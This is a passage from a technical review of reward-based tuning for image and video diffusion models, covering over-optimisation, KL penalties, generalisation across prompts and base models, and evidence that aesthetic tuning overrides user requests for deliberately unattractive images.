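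Retraining the scorer was not enough by itself. Su and colleagues also trained the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9, without a loss term pulling its features towards those of real videos. Motion rose to 89.67 by step 300, then sank to 19.44 by step 750. The updated scorer gave both real and generated videos scores of about 0.55, so the generator never reached its target and the loss kept pushing its scores up. When the target was the score of a matching real video, the loss stopped pushing on 44% of steps. In runs from the same starting point, motion fell to 56.94 with the fixed target and stayed at 69.44 with the matched one.

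The size of CoRe's gain is uncertain. In the appendix, two runs of the full method average 81.0 and 81.4 across the six measures, no better than the base model. Each variant's generator also trained for only 100 steps from the shared checkpoint, too few to rule out a later collapse. Some of the added motion may be imitation, since Su and colleagues found that the feature term makes the generator copy the movement in the real video.

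### Does a KL penalty help or only slow training?

A restrained model can look better because it has learned less. In He and colleagues' results on GenEval, a model with a KL penalty had much better HPSv3 and diversity scores after 2,000 steps than one without, but its GenEval score was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the model without the penalty. A fair test compares models at equal reward or equal diversity.

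DPOK (2023) adds a KL penalty to the kind of policy-gradient training that DDPO uses. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method until the aesthetic score was close to 6.0. FID was 63 with DPOK and 95 with DDPO. Diversity, measured by LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images, was 0.646 for the base model, 0.643 with DPOK and 0.601 with DDPO. However, DDPO had the higher ImageReward score, at 0.897 to DPOK's 0.793. The methods also use different sampling formulas, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

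Neupane and colleagues compare methods at equal reward and at equal diversity. Their method, iADD, trains only five of the 20 denoising steps at first and gradually adds the rest. While generating training images, it drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. With CLIP similarity as the reward and prompts such as "a dog washing dishes", iADD reached a reward of 0.383 and a diversity of 1.304, compared with 0.389 and 1.275 for DanceGRPO. iADD needed 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a reward that DDPO reached in 2.6.

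Their test of KL penalties covers DPOK, iADD and B²-DiffuRL, which starts by training the late denoising steps.

| Method, with KL penalty | Diversity at reward 0.38 | Reward at diversity 1.285 |
|---|---|---|
| DPOK | 1.2855 | 0.3582 |
| B²-DiffuRL | 1.2784 | 0.3646 |
| iADD | 1.3002 | 0.3800 |

Every row includes the penalty, so the table can't show what the penalty adds. The figures for DPOK are also hard to reconcile. If its diversity was 1.2855 at a reward of 0.38, its reward at a diversity of 1.285 should be about 0.38 too, unless it reached that diversity more than once, at different rewards. The diversity measure is a version of the Inception score, which also rises when individual images become clearer. Neupane and colleagues state that iADD did better without a KL penalty, which suggests the penalty adds little when another restraint is already in place, but doesn't show whether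 it helps ordinary reward training.

Passaro and colleagues ran a better test. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with RAM, a method that weights the denoising loss on the model's own images by their reward, and changed only the strength of the KL penalty between runs. They evaluated each run at the first checkpoint that reached the target score, and measured drift as the FID between the tuned model's images and the base model's images for the same prompt.

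| Target | KL strength | Drift | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval 0.95 | 1 | 133 | 0.163 |
| | 2 | 117 | 0.170 |
| | 3 | 113 | 0.184 |
| | 4 | Target missed | – |
| Text accuracy 0.96 | 2 | 219 | 0.128 |
| | 4 | 138 | 0.185 |
| | 5 | 137 | 0.192 |
| | 6 | Target missed | – |

At equal reward, a stronger penalty left the model closer to the base model and its images more varied. The penalty therefore improved the trade-off as well as slowing training, though Passaro and colleagues didn't include a run without one. Reaching the text target took about twice as long at strength 5 as at strength 2. There is no sharp threshold at which the penalty becomes too strong, since strength 3 also missed the text target on at least one of three runs. All runs had the same compute budget, so some that missed might have reached the target with longer training. Liu and colleagues report that a model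 trained for longer with a suitable penalty matched the reward of one trained without a penalty.

Even the best setting left diversity on GenEval 39% below the base model's 0.302. One reason may be that the penalty acts on the network's prediction at each step, while diversity is a property of the finished images. Passaro and colleagues therefore kept the KL penalty and added a second reward. In one version, this reward is higher for images that are far from the model's other images for the prompt and close to the base model's images. This raised diversity at the GenEval target to 0.200, still a third below the base model, and increased the time per step by at most 9%. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes the best way to retain variation as an open problem.

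A KL penalty also makes it harder to learn something the base model does badly. He et al. trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to count objects for 2,000 steps. Accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, but only to 0.56 with a weak penalty and 0.41 with one four times as strong.

### An added denoising loss and early stopping

A denoising loss ties the model to real examples instead of to the base model's predictions. In Su and colleagues' video runs, the model collapsed within 100 steps without this loss and declined over 1,000 steps with it. Lee and colleagues had found a similar effect when training on reward-weighted images, where a denoising loss on web images reversed much of the worsening in FID without lowering the reward. However, the model also learns the examples' faults, and Su and colleagues suggest that low-resolution training videos lowered CoRe's image quality.

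Early stopping needs no extra loss, but it requires a measure of quality other than the reward and works only if quality improves before it declines. When Su and colleagues retrained the scorer but kept the fixed target, the six-measure average peaked at 83.60 at step 300, nearly equal to CoRe's best result, and fell to 73.42 by step 750. Stopping at the peak would have kept most of the benefit. In the anchored run against a frozen scorer, motion and image quality were already below the base model's at the first checkpoint, so no later checkpoint was a good place to stop.

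In image models, stopping early limits the damage but lowers the reward. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) reports that diversity and faithfulness to the prompt fell sharply as ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores. Early stopping doesn't replace a KL penalty, though. Passaro and colleagues' weakly penalised models had drifted further from the base model than the strongly penalised ones, even at the first checkpoint to reach the target.

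### Several rewards at once

Adding a second scorer helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If one scorer overrates an image by 0.3 and another underrates it by 0.2, their average is off by only 0.05, but if both overrate it by 0.3, the average is still off by 0.3. Many reward models favour smooth images, so averaging them doesn't remove that bias. Shen and colleagues found that combining HPSv2.1, which favours oversaturated images, with CLIP, which favours underexposed ones, led to a compromise between the two biases without removing either.

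The extra rewards can also compete with the main one. He et al. trained on a reward mixture of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward, and text accuracy rose much more slowly than with their method, GARDO.

GARDO uses the additional scorers to decide which images get the KL penalty. It ranks each image within its batch by the training reward and by the two other scorers. An image that ranks far higher on the training reward than on the other two is suspect, and only the most suspect images, about 10%, get the penalty. GARDO also moves the reference model forward during training and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group. The table compares runs of 2,000 steps on GenEval.

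| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO, without the diversity weighting | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised model's GenEval score and kept much more of the HPSv3 score. The run with a penalty on every image also does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Without a KL penalty, removing the division alone raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91.

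### Relative rewards

Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, is meant to cancel a scorer's bias by scoring the same image with two versions of the prompt. One begins with a desired quality, such as "Realistic photo", and the other with an unwanted one, such as "CG Render". The reward is the first score minus the second. If an image scores 0.30 with the first prompt and 0.27 with the second, the reward is 0.03. A red tint that adds 0.02 to both scores leaves the reward unchanged. The bias cancels exactly only if it is the same for both prompts.

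SRPO also changes which denoising steps it trains. It adds known noise to a finished image, has the network remove a small part of that noise, and subtracts the rest exactly. The scorer then receives a clear image even for very noisy steps, so SRPO can train the early steps that ReFL leaves out. It gives less weight to late steps, where Shen and colleagues found most over-optimisation.

They tested this step-by-step training, called Direct-Align, with and without the relative reward.

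| Model | HPSv2.1 | Excellent realism | Excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| Direct-Align with the ordinary reward | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

SRPO left the HPSv2.1 score unchanged while annotators' ratings rose severalfold. Training the early steps with the ordinary reward didn't achieve this, so the relative reward seems to be the main cause. However, the words added to the prompts for that reward described realism, which makes the result partly a success at steering images towards a chosen look. Adding realism words to the base model's prompts did not produce equally good photorealistic images.

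SRPO depends on how well the scorer has learned the words it is given. Words that were common in the scorer's training data, such as "painting", worked well, while the rarer "Cyberpunk" produced grid-like artefacts. Shen and colleagues didn't measure how much the images SRPO produces for the same prompt differ, so its effect on diversity is unknown.

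## Whether the gains carry over to new prompts, base models and domains

Developers tune a model on a limited set of prompts, but users can enter any prompt. Developers may also want to reuse the same curated data on another base model, or to adapt a general model to one domain, such as anime or X-rays. Each case needs its own test, because a method that works well on new prompts can still fail on a new base model.

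### New prompts

The earliest test, in 2023, used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the aesthetic score on prompts naming 45 common animals, then measured the score on 38 other animals and 50 everyday objects, such as toasters and coffee cups. The improvement carried over very well to the new animals and less well to the objects. The training had turned naturalistic pictures into artistic drawings, and such a change in style can apply to objects almost as easily as to animals. Another model was trained on prompts for animals doing three activities, such as riding a bike. In example images, it also followed prompts with new activities, such as "a duck taking an exam".

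Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change in prompts, from simple to complex, in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking*. Their method, TailorPO, applies DPO to the model's own output. D3PO, an earlier method of this kind, generates two complete images and assumes that every denoising step behind the better image was also better, which isn't always true. TailorPO compares individual steps instead.

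1. From one noisy image $x_t$, the model draws two slightly cleaner versions.
2. The program estimates the finished image from each version, and the reward model scores both estimates.
3. The DPO loss makes the higher-scoring version more probable.
4. Generation continues from that version.

Because both versions start from the same $x_t$, the update moves the network's prediction in the direction $x_{t-1}^w - x_{t-1}^l$, from the rejected version towards the preferred one. If they started from different noisy images, the update would include an extra term that could point towards the rejected version. A variant, TailorPO-G, also moves the preferred version along the reward's gradient before training on it.

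Ren and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the 45 animal prompts, with a separate model for each reward, and tested the models on 500 complex prompts from Pick-a-Pic. The table gives each model's improvement over the base model on the reward it was trained on.

| Reward | Gain on animal prompts | Gain on complex prompts | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Small JPEG files | 98.8 | 91.6 | 93% |
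| PickScore | 0.14 | 0.11 | 79% |
| Aesthetic score | 0.87 | 0.57 | 66% |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.15 | 27% |

The file-size reward doesn't take the prompt into account, so it makes sense that its gain carried over to new prompts. ImageReward partly measures faithfulness to the prompt, and most of its gain disappeared. HPSv2 also takes the prompt into account, yet almost all of its gain remained, perhaps because the model had learned a look that scores well on HPSv2 whatever the prompt. A higher training reward on new prompts may also reflect over-optimisation that has carried over. For example, the TailorPO-G model trained on HPSv2 had a lower aesthetic score and a lower PickScore than the base model even on the animal prompts. Ren and colleagues collected human judgements only for the animal prompts.

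Some gains can reverse on different prompts. In the same test, SPO, which also compares individual denoising steps, raised PickScore by 0.18 on the animal prompts but lowered it by 0.58 on the complex ones.

*D-Fusion* (Hu, Zhang and Kuang, 2025) stayed much closer to the training prompts. In ordinary preference pairs, two images for one prompt usually differ in background, pose and style as well as in faithfulness to the prompt, so training can't isolate what made one better. D-Fusion addresses this by taking an image that matches the prompt and one that doesn't, and using cross-attention to locate the requested objects in the matching image. The model then regenerates the failed image from the same starting noise, but in that region it uses the matching image's self-attention features, which control how parts of a picture depend on each other. The new image looks much like the failed one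 but shows the right content. Because the model generates it step by step, it also produces the noisy intermediate versions that this form of DPO needs and that a hand-edited image would lack.

They tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 separately on three prompt templates, each with 40 training prompts and 40 test prompts. The test prompts were new but followed the same templates. For the first template, every prompt in both sets combined one of 45 animals with one of three activities. The table gives CLIP similarity on the test prompts.

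| Template | Base model | DPO | DPO with D-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and activity | 0.3725 | 0.3733 | 0.3758 |
| Colour, material and object | 0.3396 | 0.3407 | 0.3446 |
| Positions of two objects | 0.3213 | 0.3230 | 0.3276 |

D-Fusion's gains are about four times those of plain DPO, but all are small. The base model's scores for the first and third templates differ by 0.051, which is eight times D-Fusion's largest gain. CLIP similarity was also the training reward, so the table shows that this reward rose slightly on closely related prompts.

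A more demanding test leaves a whole kind of prompt out of training. *Lens* (2026), which describes a text-to-image model, does this with prompts that ask for written text in the image. GPT-4.1 wrote the reinforcement learning prompts from a detailed list of subjects and categories, and *Lens* compares training with and without the text-rendering prompts on two text-rendering benchmarks. It concludes that gaps in the training prompts limit generalisation, and recommends prompts that cover the pre-training data as fully as possible. The number of prompts seems to matter less, since training on half of the set instead of a quarter raised the GenEval score only from 0.916 to 0.920. Together with the ImageReward result for TailorPO, these findings suggest that a general look carries over to new prompts more easily than a specific skill does.

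### New base models

A good curated dataset is expensive, so developers would like to reuse it when a better base model appears. However, the gains may not carry over. Fine-tuning on Alchemist made the images from some versions of Stable Diffusion more attractive, but it increased defects in images from the largest version.

In a much larger comparison, *Match & Choose*, Lewandowski, Chen and Birke (2025) tuned ten base models on each of 32 captioned image sets, always using LoRA, 10,000 steps and the same learning rate. They measured how far each model's images were from the target set, using FID calculated with CLIP features. Most models moved closer to their target, but by very different amounts, and a few moved further away. No model was best on every dataset. SDXL and Kolors, for example, had almost opposite results on anime, cartoons and Pokémon cards.

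A model's score before tuning was a poor guide to its score afterwards. Choosing the best untuned model for a dataset gave the best tuned model only 3.5% of the time, less than the 10% expected from a random choice. On average, the model chosen this way scored 24 FID points worse after tuning than the best one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 0.86 billion weights, ranked sixth on average after tuning, ahead of Flux with 11.9 billion. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that larger models are harder to adapt to specific data. Tuning every model with the same settings may also have put some at a disadvantage, since a learning rate that suits a small network may not suit a large one.

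They also built a tool that predicts the best base model for a new dataset from earlier results on similar datasets. It chose correctly 61.3% of the time, compared with 12.9% for always choosing SDXL. The benefit for the images is less clear. By one average, the tool's choices scored 1.62 points better than SDXL, but by another they were slightly further from the best possible choice, at 3.91 points against 3.78. The tool also needs many earlier results, and it did no better than guessing when 60% of them were missing.

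A model that has already been tuned may gain less because it has less room to improve. In the earlier worked example, the first round of selection raised the share of polished images by more than 52 percentage points, and the second by only 20. If the model's own images are already better than the curated ones, fine-tuning on the curated images can make the model worse.

Jarca, Hondru and colleagues (2026) give an example of such harm in *EigDiff*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer PixArt-α on the same three preference datasets, using LoRA and up to 100,000 examples from each. Before tuning, PixArt-α's PickScore was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than Stable Diffusion 1.5's. The table gives the change in PickScore.

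| Method and data | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Pick-a-Pic | +0.46 | −0.54 |
| Fine-tuning on HPDv2 | 0.00 | −1.53 |
| Fine-tuning on Rapidata | +0.48 | −0.15 |
| DPO on Pick-a-Pic | +0.57 | +0.01 |
| DPO on HPDv2 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| DPO on Rapidata | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered PixArt-α's score on all three datasets. Jarca and colleagues think the model lost some of what it had learned and moved towards the lower quality of the training images. A much shorter run on about 7,000 Pick-a-Pic images lowered the score less, which fits both explanations. DPO left PixArt-α almost unchanged, probably because its loss compares two images rather than simply training the model to reproduce the preferred one.

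### New domains

Tuning for a single domain narrows the data more sharply than tuning for quality. If every curated image is anime, the training set contains no photographs. Captions that mention anime can tie the style to that word, but the network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its output for "a photo of a dog" can still change. Researchers call the loss of earlier skills during later training catastrophic forgetting.

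Jarca and colleagues measured gains within a new domain, radiology, by fine-tuning the same two base models on captioned medical images from the ROCO dataset. They scored the results with BiomedCLIP, a medical counterpart of CLIP that measures how well an image matches its caption.

| Training images | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-α |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| 7,168 selected images | 21.2 | 20.9 |
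| All 42,050 images | 24.5 | 24.3 |

PixArt-α's lead on ordinary prompts gave it no advantage on X-rays. The full dataset also worked much better than the selected images, whereas on Pick-a-Pic the longer run did PixArt-α more harm. A hundred photographs were enough to bring out a skill that Emu's base model probably already had, but the low starting scores suggest that the two models fine-tuned on X-rays knew little about them and had to learn the subject itself. A high BiomedCLIP score doesn't mean that an image is medically correct.

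Neither this study nor *Match & Choose* measured whether the models got worse outside their target domains. Jarca and colleagues didn't test the radiology models on ordinary prompts, and Lewandowski and colleagues scored each model only on its target dataset. A model tuned on anime could have become much worse at generating photographs without any effect on its anime score. A simple test would be to compare the photographs a model generates before and after tuning on anime or paintings.

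The measured cases of forgetting come from other kinds of tuning. PixArt-α's drop after fine-tuning on HPDv2 is one likely case, and He and colleagues' text-drawing model, whose GenEval score fell, is another. Later tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. But tuning on a narrow dataset doesn't always harm other styles. The model that Chen and colleagues tuned on photographs also improved at anime and concept art.

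### Applying the preference during generation

All these side effects come from changing weights that every prompt depends on. A developer can instead leave the base model unchanged and apply the preference during image generation. This also makes the objective easier to change, whereas a tuned model must be retrained for each new objective, as Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SwiftExplorer*.

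One way to do this needs no training of the diffusion model. At each step, the program estimates the finished image, calculates how changing each part of the noisy image would affect the reward, and adjusts the noisy image to increase it. Yan and colleagues warn that constantly pushing in the same direction narrows the range of images and can lead to reward hacking. The method can also be slow. When DDPO's developers tried a version of it, each image took almost two minutes, compared with four seconds for a tuned model, and the aesthetic score rose much less.

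Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, do the training in advance but keep its result separate from the base model. They make two copies of the base model and fine-tune one on the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic and the other on the rejected images. During generation, the program runs all three networks at each step and combines their noise predictions:

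$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + w\,(\epsilon_{+} - \epsilon_{-})$$

Here $\epsilon_+$ comes from the copy trained on preferred images, $\epsilon_-$ from the copy trained on rejected ones, and $w$ is the strength. If the base model predicts 0.20 for some element, the preferred copy 0.23 and the rejected copy 0.21, a strength of 5 gives 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.30. Anything both copies learned equally, such as the usual subjects of Pick-a-Pic images, cancels out. Setting $w$ to zero gives back the base model. Jiang and colleagues call the method cPGD. A simpler version, PGD, uses the difference between a DPO-tuned model and the base model.

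The copies need only a little training, because guidance amplifies what they learn. Jiang and colleagues trained the two cPGD copies for 500 steps and argue that this reduces overfitting to the preference data. Scores generally rose as guidance strength increased to about 6 and then fell, but they fell less for copies trained for fewer steps.

The generalisation test used prompts from Pick-a-Pic, the source of the training data, and from two other collections. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each method's image scored higher than the untuned model's, averaged over six automatic scorers.

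| Base model and method | Pick-a-Pic | HPDv2 | PartiPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 66.3 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| SDXL, PGD | 69.4 | 71.1 | 71.2 |
| SDXL, cPGD | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 65.3 | 67.2 | 62.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD | 67.0 | 65.9 | 60.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, cPGD | 69.3 | 77.7 | 68.3 |

cPGD beat Diffusion-DPO on every set of prompts, which is good evidence that its advantage isn't limited to the training prompts. The evidence that Diffusion-DPO generalises badly is weaker. On SDXL, its win rate fell by only 2.3 points from Pick-a-Pic to PartiPrompts. With 424 Pick-a-Pic prompts, chance alone could produce a drop of that size. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, PGD lost more than Diffusion-DPO did on PartiPrompts and ended up below it.

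In a human study, 20 participants saw six images for each of 55 prompts and chose up to three they liked. They picked PGD's image 45.5% of the time, cPGD's 33.0%, Diffusion-DPO's 29.5% and the untuned model's 18.9%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this format favours images with a distinctive style, which may have helped PGD.

The extra networks double the generation time in PGD and triple it in cPGD. Guiding only the first 10 of 50 steps cuts cPGD's time to 1.4 times that of plain SDXL, but it also lowers the PickScore win rate from 79.1% to 70.2%.

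A developer can avoid the extra computation by merging the networks. For PGD on SDXL, Jiang and colleagues added six times the difference between the tuned and original weights to the original weights. The merged model won 76.9% of comparisons on Pick-a-Pic prompts, compared with 69.4% for PGD, and ran as fast as plain SDXL. They chose the factor of six by trying several values, and the comparison covers only Pick-a-Pic. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from training lightly and then amplifying the change, which may not require keeping the base model separate.

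Separate modules can guide other base models without new training. Jiang and colleagues applied the PGD module for SDXL to three tuned versions of SDXL and again measured the average win rate over the untuned model on Pick-a-Pic prompts.

| Model that the module guided | Without the module | With the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SDXL | 50.0 | 69.4 | 19.4 |
| Tuned with MaPO | 61.6 | 73.8 | 12.2 |
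| Tuned with Diffusion-DPO | 66.3 | 75.0 | 8.7 |
| Tuned with SPO | 77.0 | 80.1 | 3.1 |

Models that already scored higher gained less, partly because a win rate can't exceed 100%. Guidance also restored some of the prompt faithfulness that the SPO version had lost. Its win rate against untuned SDXL on CLIP similarity rose from 33% to 54% with cPGD.

The SDXL modules also improved KOALA, a model with a different architecture, on all four scorers that Jiang and colleagues tried. The modules transferred because KOALA and SDXL use the same image compressor, so the same latent values represent the same image in both. A base model with a different compressor would need newly trained modules.

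## Requests that conflict with the average preference

Most of the scorers used for these results estimate how much people like an image on average, but some users want something else. A photographer may ask for motion blur, a designer for clashing colours, and a poster artist for a frightened crowd in flat light. A model that turned all three requests into sharp, bright, cheerful pictures could still earn high preference scores.

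In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) argue that tuning towards general preferences has this effect. The paper appeared at ICML in 2026 as *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*. Their argument has four premises.

1. Reward models encode an average taste and apply it even when the prompt asks for something different.
2. Tuning against these models carries the taste into the image generator.
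3. The tuned generator then overrides explicit requests for blurred, harsh or sad images.
4. Overriding such a request wrongs the user, even if most people would prefer the result.

Experiments can test the first three, while the fourth is a value judgement. Guo and colleagues accept an average taste as a statistical fact but object to applying it to a person who has asked for something else.

### Asking for bad pictures on purpose

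The researchers took 300 random captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four qualities, such as clarity, lighting, colour or emotion, from the labelling guide of VisionReward, a reward model that rates such qualities separately. Qwen3-VL, a large vision-language model, then used the guide's descriptions of bad ratings to rewrite the caption as a request for traits that would be rated badly. For example, "A cat on a sofa" might become a request for a dim, blurred picture of a cat on a sofa.

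Ten image models each made one picture from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. Qwen3-VL then judged which picture matched the altered prompt better. A trial succeeded if Qwen3-VL chose the picture made from the altered prompt, and a tie counted as a failure. This test is easy to pass, because the other picture came from a caption that didn't mention the traits, and even a slight advantage was enough.

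To check Qwen3-VL as a judge, 18 people each rated ten items from a set of 40. Its ratings matched their rounded average 85% of the time under this scoring rule, and 92% with ties excluded. However, few users would request three or four faults at once, so the success rates don't show how often the models fail real artists.

### How reward models score these pictures

To test the first premise, Guo and colleagues gave each reward model both pictures and the altered prompt, and checked whether the better match got the higher score. Judging from the reported accuracy and F1 figures, the altered prompt's picture was the better match in about nine out of ten pairs. A program that always chose it would therefore be about 90% accurate without analyzing the pictures.

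This shortcut doesn't improve a scorer's AUROC, which is the probability that the scorer favours the altered prompt's picture more strongly in a random pair where that picture is the right answer than in a random pair where it is the wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Scorer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.888 |
| CLIP | 0.810 |
| PickScore | 0.713 |
| ImageReward | 0.709 |
| HPS, first version | 0.650 |
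| MPS | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.385 |

The altered prompts were not too complicated for small networks such as BLIP and CLIP, which learned to match images with text and had no preference training. ImageReward is built on BLIP, and PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on CLIP, which suggests that preference training caused much of the drop. The result for HPSv3 is harder to explain because the test didn't include an untuned version of Qwen2-VL, the network HPSv3 is built on. All the figures are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because AUROC depends heavily on the few pairs in which the original picture was the better match.

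A second test changed only the emotion. Nano Banana, Google's image model, made a picture expressing happiness and then edited it to show sadness, anger or fear, under instructions to change nothing else. Each scorer rated the happy picture and an edited one against a prompt asking for the negative emotion. The table gives the share of cases in which the picture with the requested emotion scored higher.

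| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

Differences in subject or style can't easily explain these results. But every negative picture had gone through an extra round of editing, and traces of that editing may partly explain HPSv3's scores. Editing sad pictures to look happy would separate the effect of emotion from the effect of editing.

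Guo and colleagues also scored real art. HPSv3 gave Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) a score of 1.73, although the prompt asked for Fauvism, a movement the painting helped to start. Nano Banana's pictures for ordinary captions, by comparison, averaged 12.1. About 10,000 other artworks also scored lower than generated images, and some reward models ranked them below the output of early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The cause may be unfamiliarity, since reward models see few paintings in training. Guo and colleagues argue that training on such scores discourages these styles whatever the cause.

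Group-based methods such as DanceGRPO compare only images made for the same prompt. If every image in a group is Fauvist, equally low scores do not change the model. Training makes the style less likely only when a more conventional image in the same group scores higher. The altered prompts and the emotion test examine that situation directly, so they are better evidence than the artworks.

### Whose choices the scores average

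HPSv3, which did worst in both tests, used annotators from a crowdsourcing company for its training data. Its developers, Ma and colleagues, report that 56% of the annotators were women and 89% were between 18 and 40, and that the group included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. The developers consider this group well suited to capturing the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", but they give no breakdown by country.

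Applicants had to match professional artists' choices on trial pairs, so someone who consistently likes rough or plain pictures would probably have failed the entry test. The artists agreed with each other only about 80% of the time.

The instructions then told annotators to weigh fineness of detail, artistry and aesthetics as well as how closely the image matched the text. An annotator could follow them and still choose a beautiful picture over one that matched the prompt better. This supports the first premise more directly than any of the scores, because trading faithfulness against appeal was part of the annotation task.

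Filtering for strong agreement, as Ma and colleagues do, can remove almost all evidence of a minority preference. In a simplified version of their filter, nine annotators judge each pair of images, and the pair is kept if at least eight agree. If 20% of people prefer a stark photograph to a polished one, about 44% of such pairs are kept, and the stark photograph wins in about one in 23,000 of those. If people are evenly split, only 4% of pairs are kept.

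Ma and colleagues describe no agreement filter for about 620,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs, which came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney. Users of image generators made the Pick-a-Pic and Midjourney choices, so those pairs could reflect unusual tastes.

Krea, the maker of Krea 2, objected to averaging people's tastes when it released the earlier FLUX.1 Krea in 2025. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes Krea's example of one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. Krea argued that merging their preferences produces a model that satisfies neither.

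In a made-up example, one user scores a fashion photograph 2, a minimalist drawing 0 and a glossy compromise 1.2. Another scores the photograph 0, the drawing 2 and the compromise 1.2. The photograph and the drawing each average 1, which is less than the compromise's 1.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the two users together would choose the compromise over either of the other images 54% of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would rank the compromise first, although it is neither user's favourite.

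Some biases in a scorer do not reflect average taste, however. Krea found that the LAION aesthetic predictor favoured pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright images. Ma and colleagues found that it strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly annotated images. These biases may come from the choice of training images as much as from what people like. The first premise therefore combines two problems. A scorer can represent the majority correctly and still fail a minority, or it can misrepresent both.

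### What tuning did to the generators

For the second and third premises, Guo and colleagues compared tuned models with the models they took to be their bases. The last two columns below give the average HPSv3 score of each model's pictures, always judged against the original caption. For the altered prompts, a lower score means the model moved further from conventional appeal, as instructed.

| Model | Tuned towards | Success rate | HPSv3, original captions | HPSv3, altered prompts |
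|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | – | 56.0% | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 36.3% | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 59.7% | 13.0 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | Krea's own taste | 78.3% | 12.1 | 7.7 |
| SDXL | – | 71.7% | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Playground 2.5 | Aesthetics | 58.0% | 11.3 | 7.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | – | 70.7% | 11.7 | 6.5 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Objects, counts and positions | 72.3% | 11.5 | 6.6 |
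| The same, tuned on PickScore | General preference | 68.7% | 13.5 | 10.7 |
| Nano Banana | Undisclosed | 99.0% | 12.1 | 2.7 |

The results for DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev tuned with DanceGRPO, support the argument best. About 64% of the altered prompts failed to make its images follow the request any better, compared with 44% for FLUX.1-dev. DanceFlux's responses to requests for unattractive pictures scored higher on conventional appeal than FLUX.1-dev's ordinary pictures.

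Guo and colleagues asked several models for faces with a stated emotion and used BLIP to measure how well the images matched. The results suggest that heavy reward training did not damage DanceFlux's ability to follow prompts in general.

| Model | Angry | Fearful | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

DanceFlux became worse at all three negative emotions and better at happiness. General damage would have lowered all four scores, so this is good evidence of a bias in one direction. The failures were most common when the prompt mentioned the emotion only once and was otherwise neutral.

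DanceFlux also changed pictures that already had the requested faults. Guo and colleagues had it partly redraw successful Nano Banana pictures using the altered prompts, which raised the HPSv3 score by 3.13 on average. FLUX.1 Krea raised it by 2.18 in the same test, so even a model that follows these requests fairly well does some of this clean-up.

For a prompt about the horrors of war, DanceFlux produced a clean picture with a faintly warm mood. It scored 15.0 on HPSv3, while the other four models' pictures scored between 11.7 and 13.9. Guo and colleagues call this narrowing of expression a form of ideological "censorship", even if nobody intended it. They decline to measure it because they think no score can capture social criticism. Their case on this point therefore depends on examples, and they published a large uncurated set of images for readers to judge.

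The PickScore-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a partial exception to the third premise. Its success rate was only two percentage points below the base model's, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.57). But its pictures for the altered prompts scored 10.7 on HPSv3, against the base model's 6.5. The tuning seems to have weakened the requested faults without usually removing them. The success rate doesn't reflect this, because a slightly blurred picture counts as much as a very blurred one.

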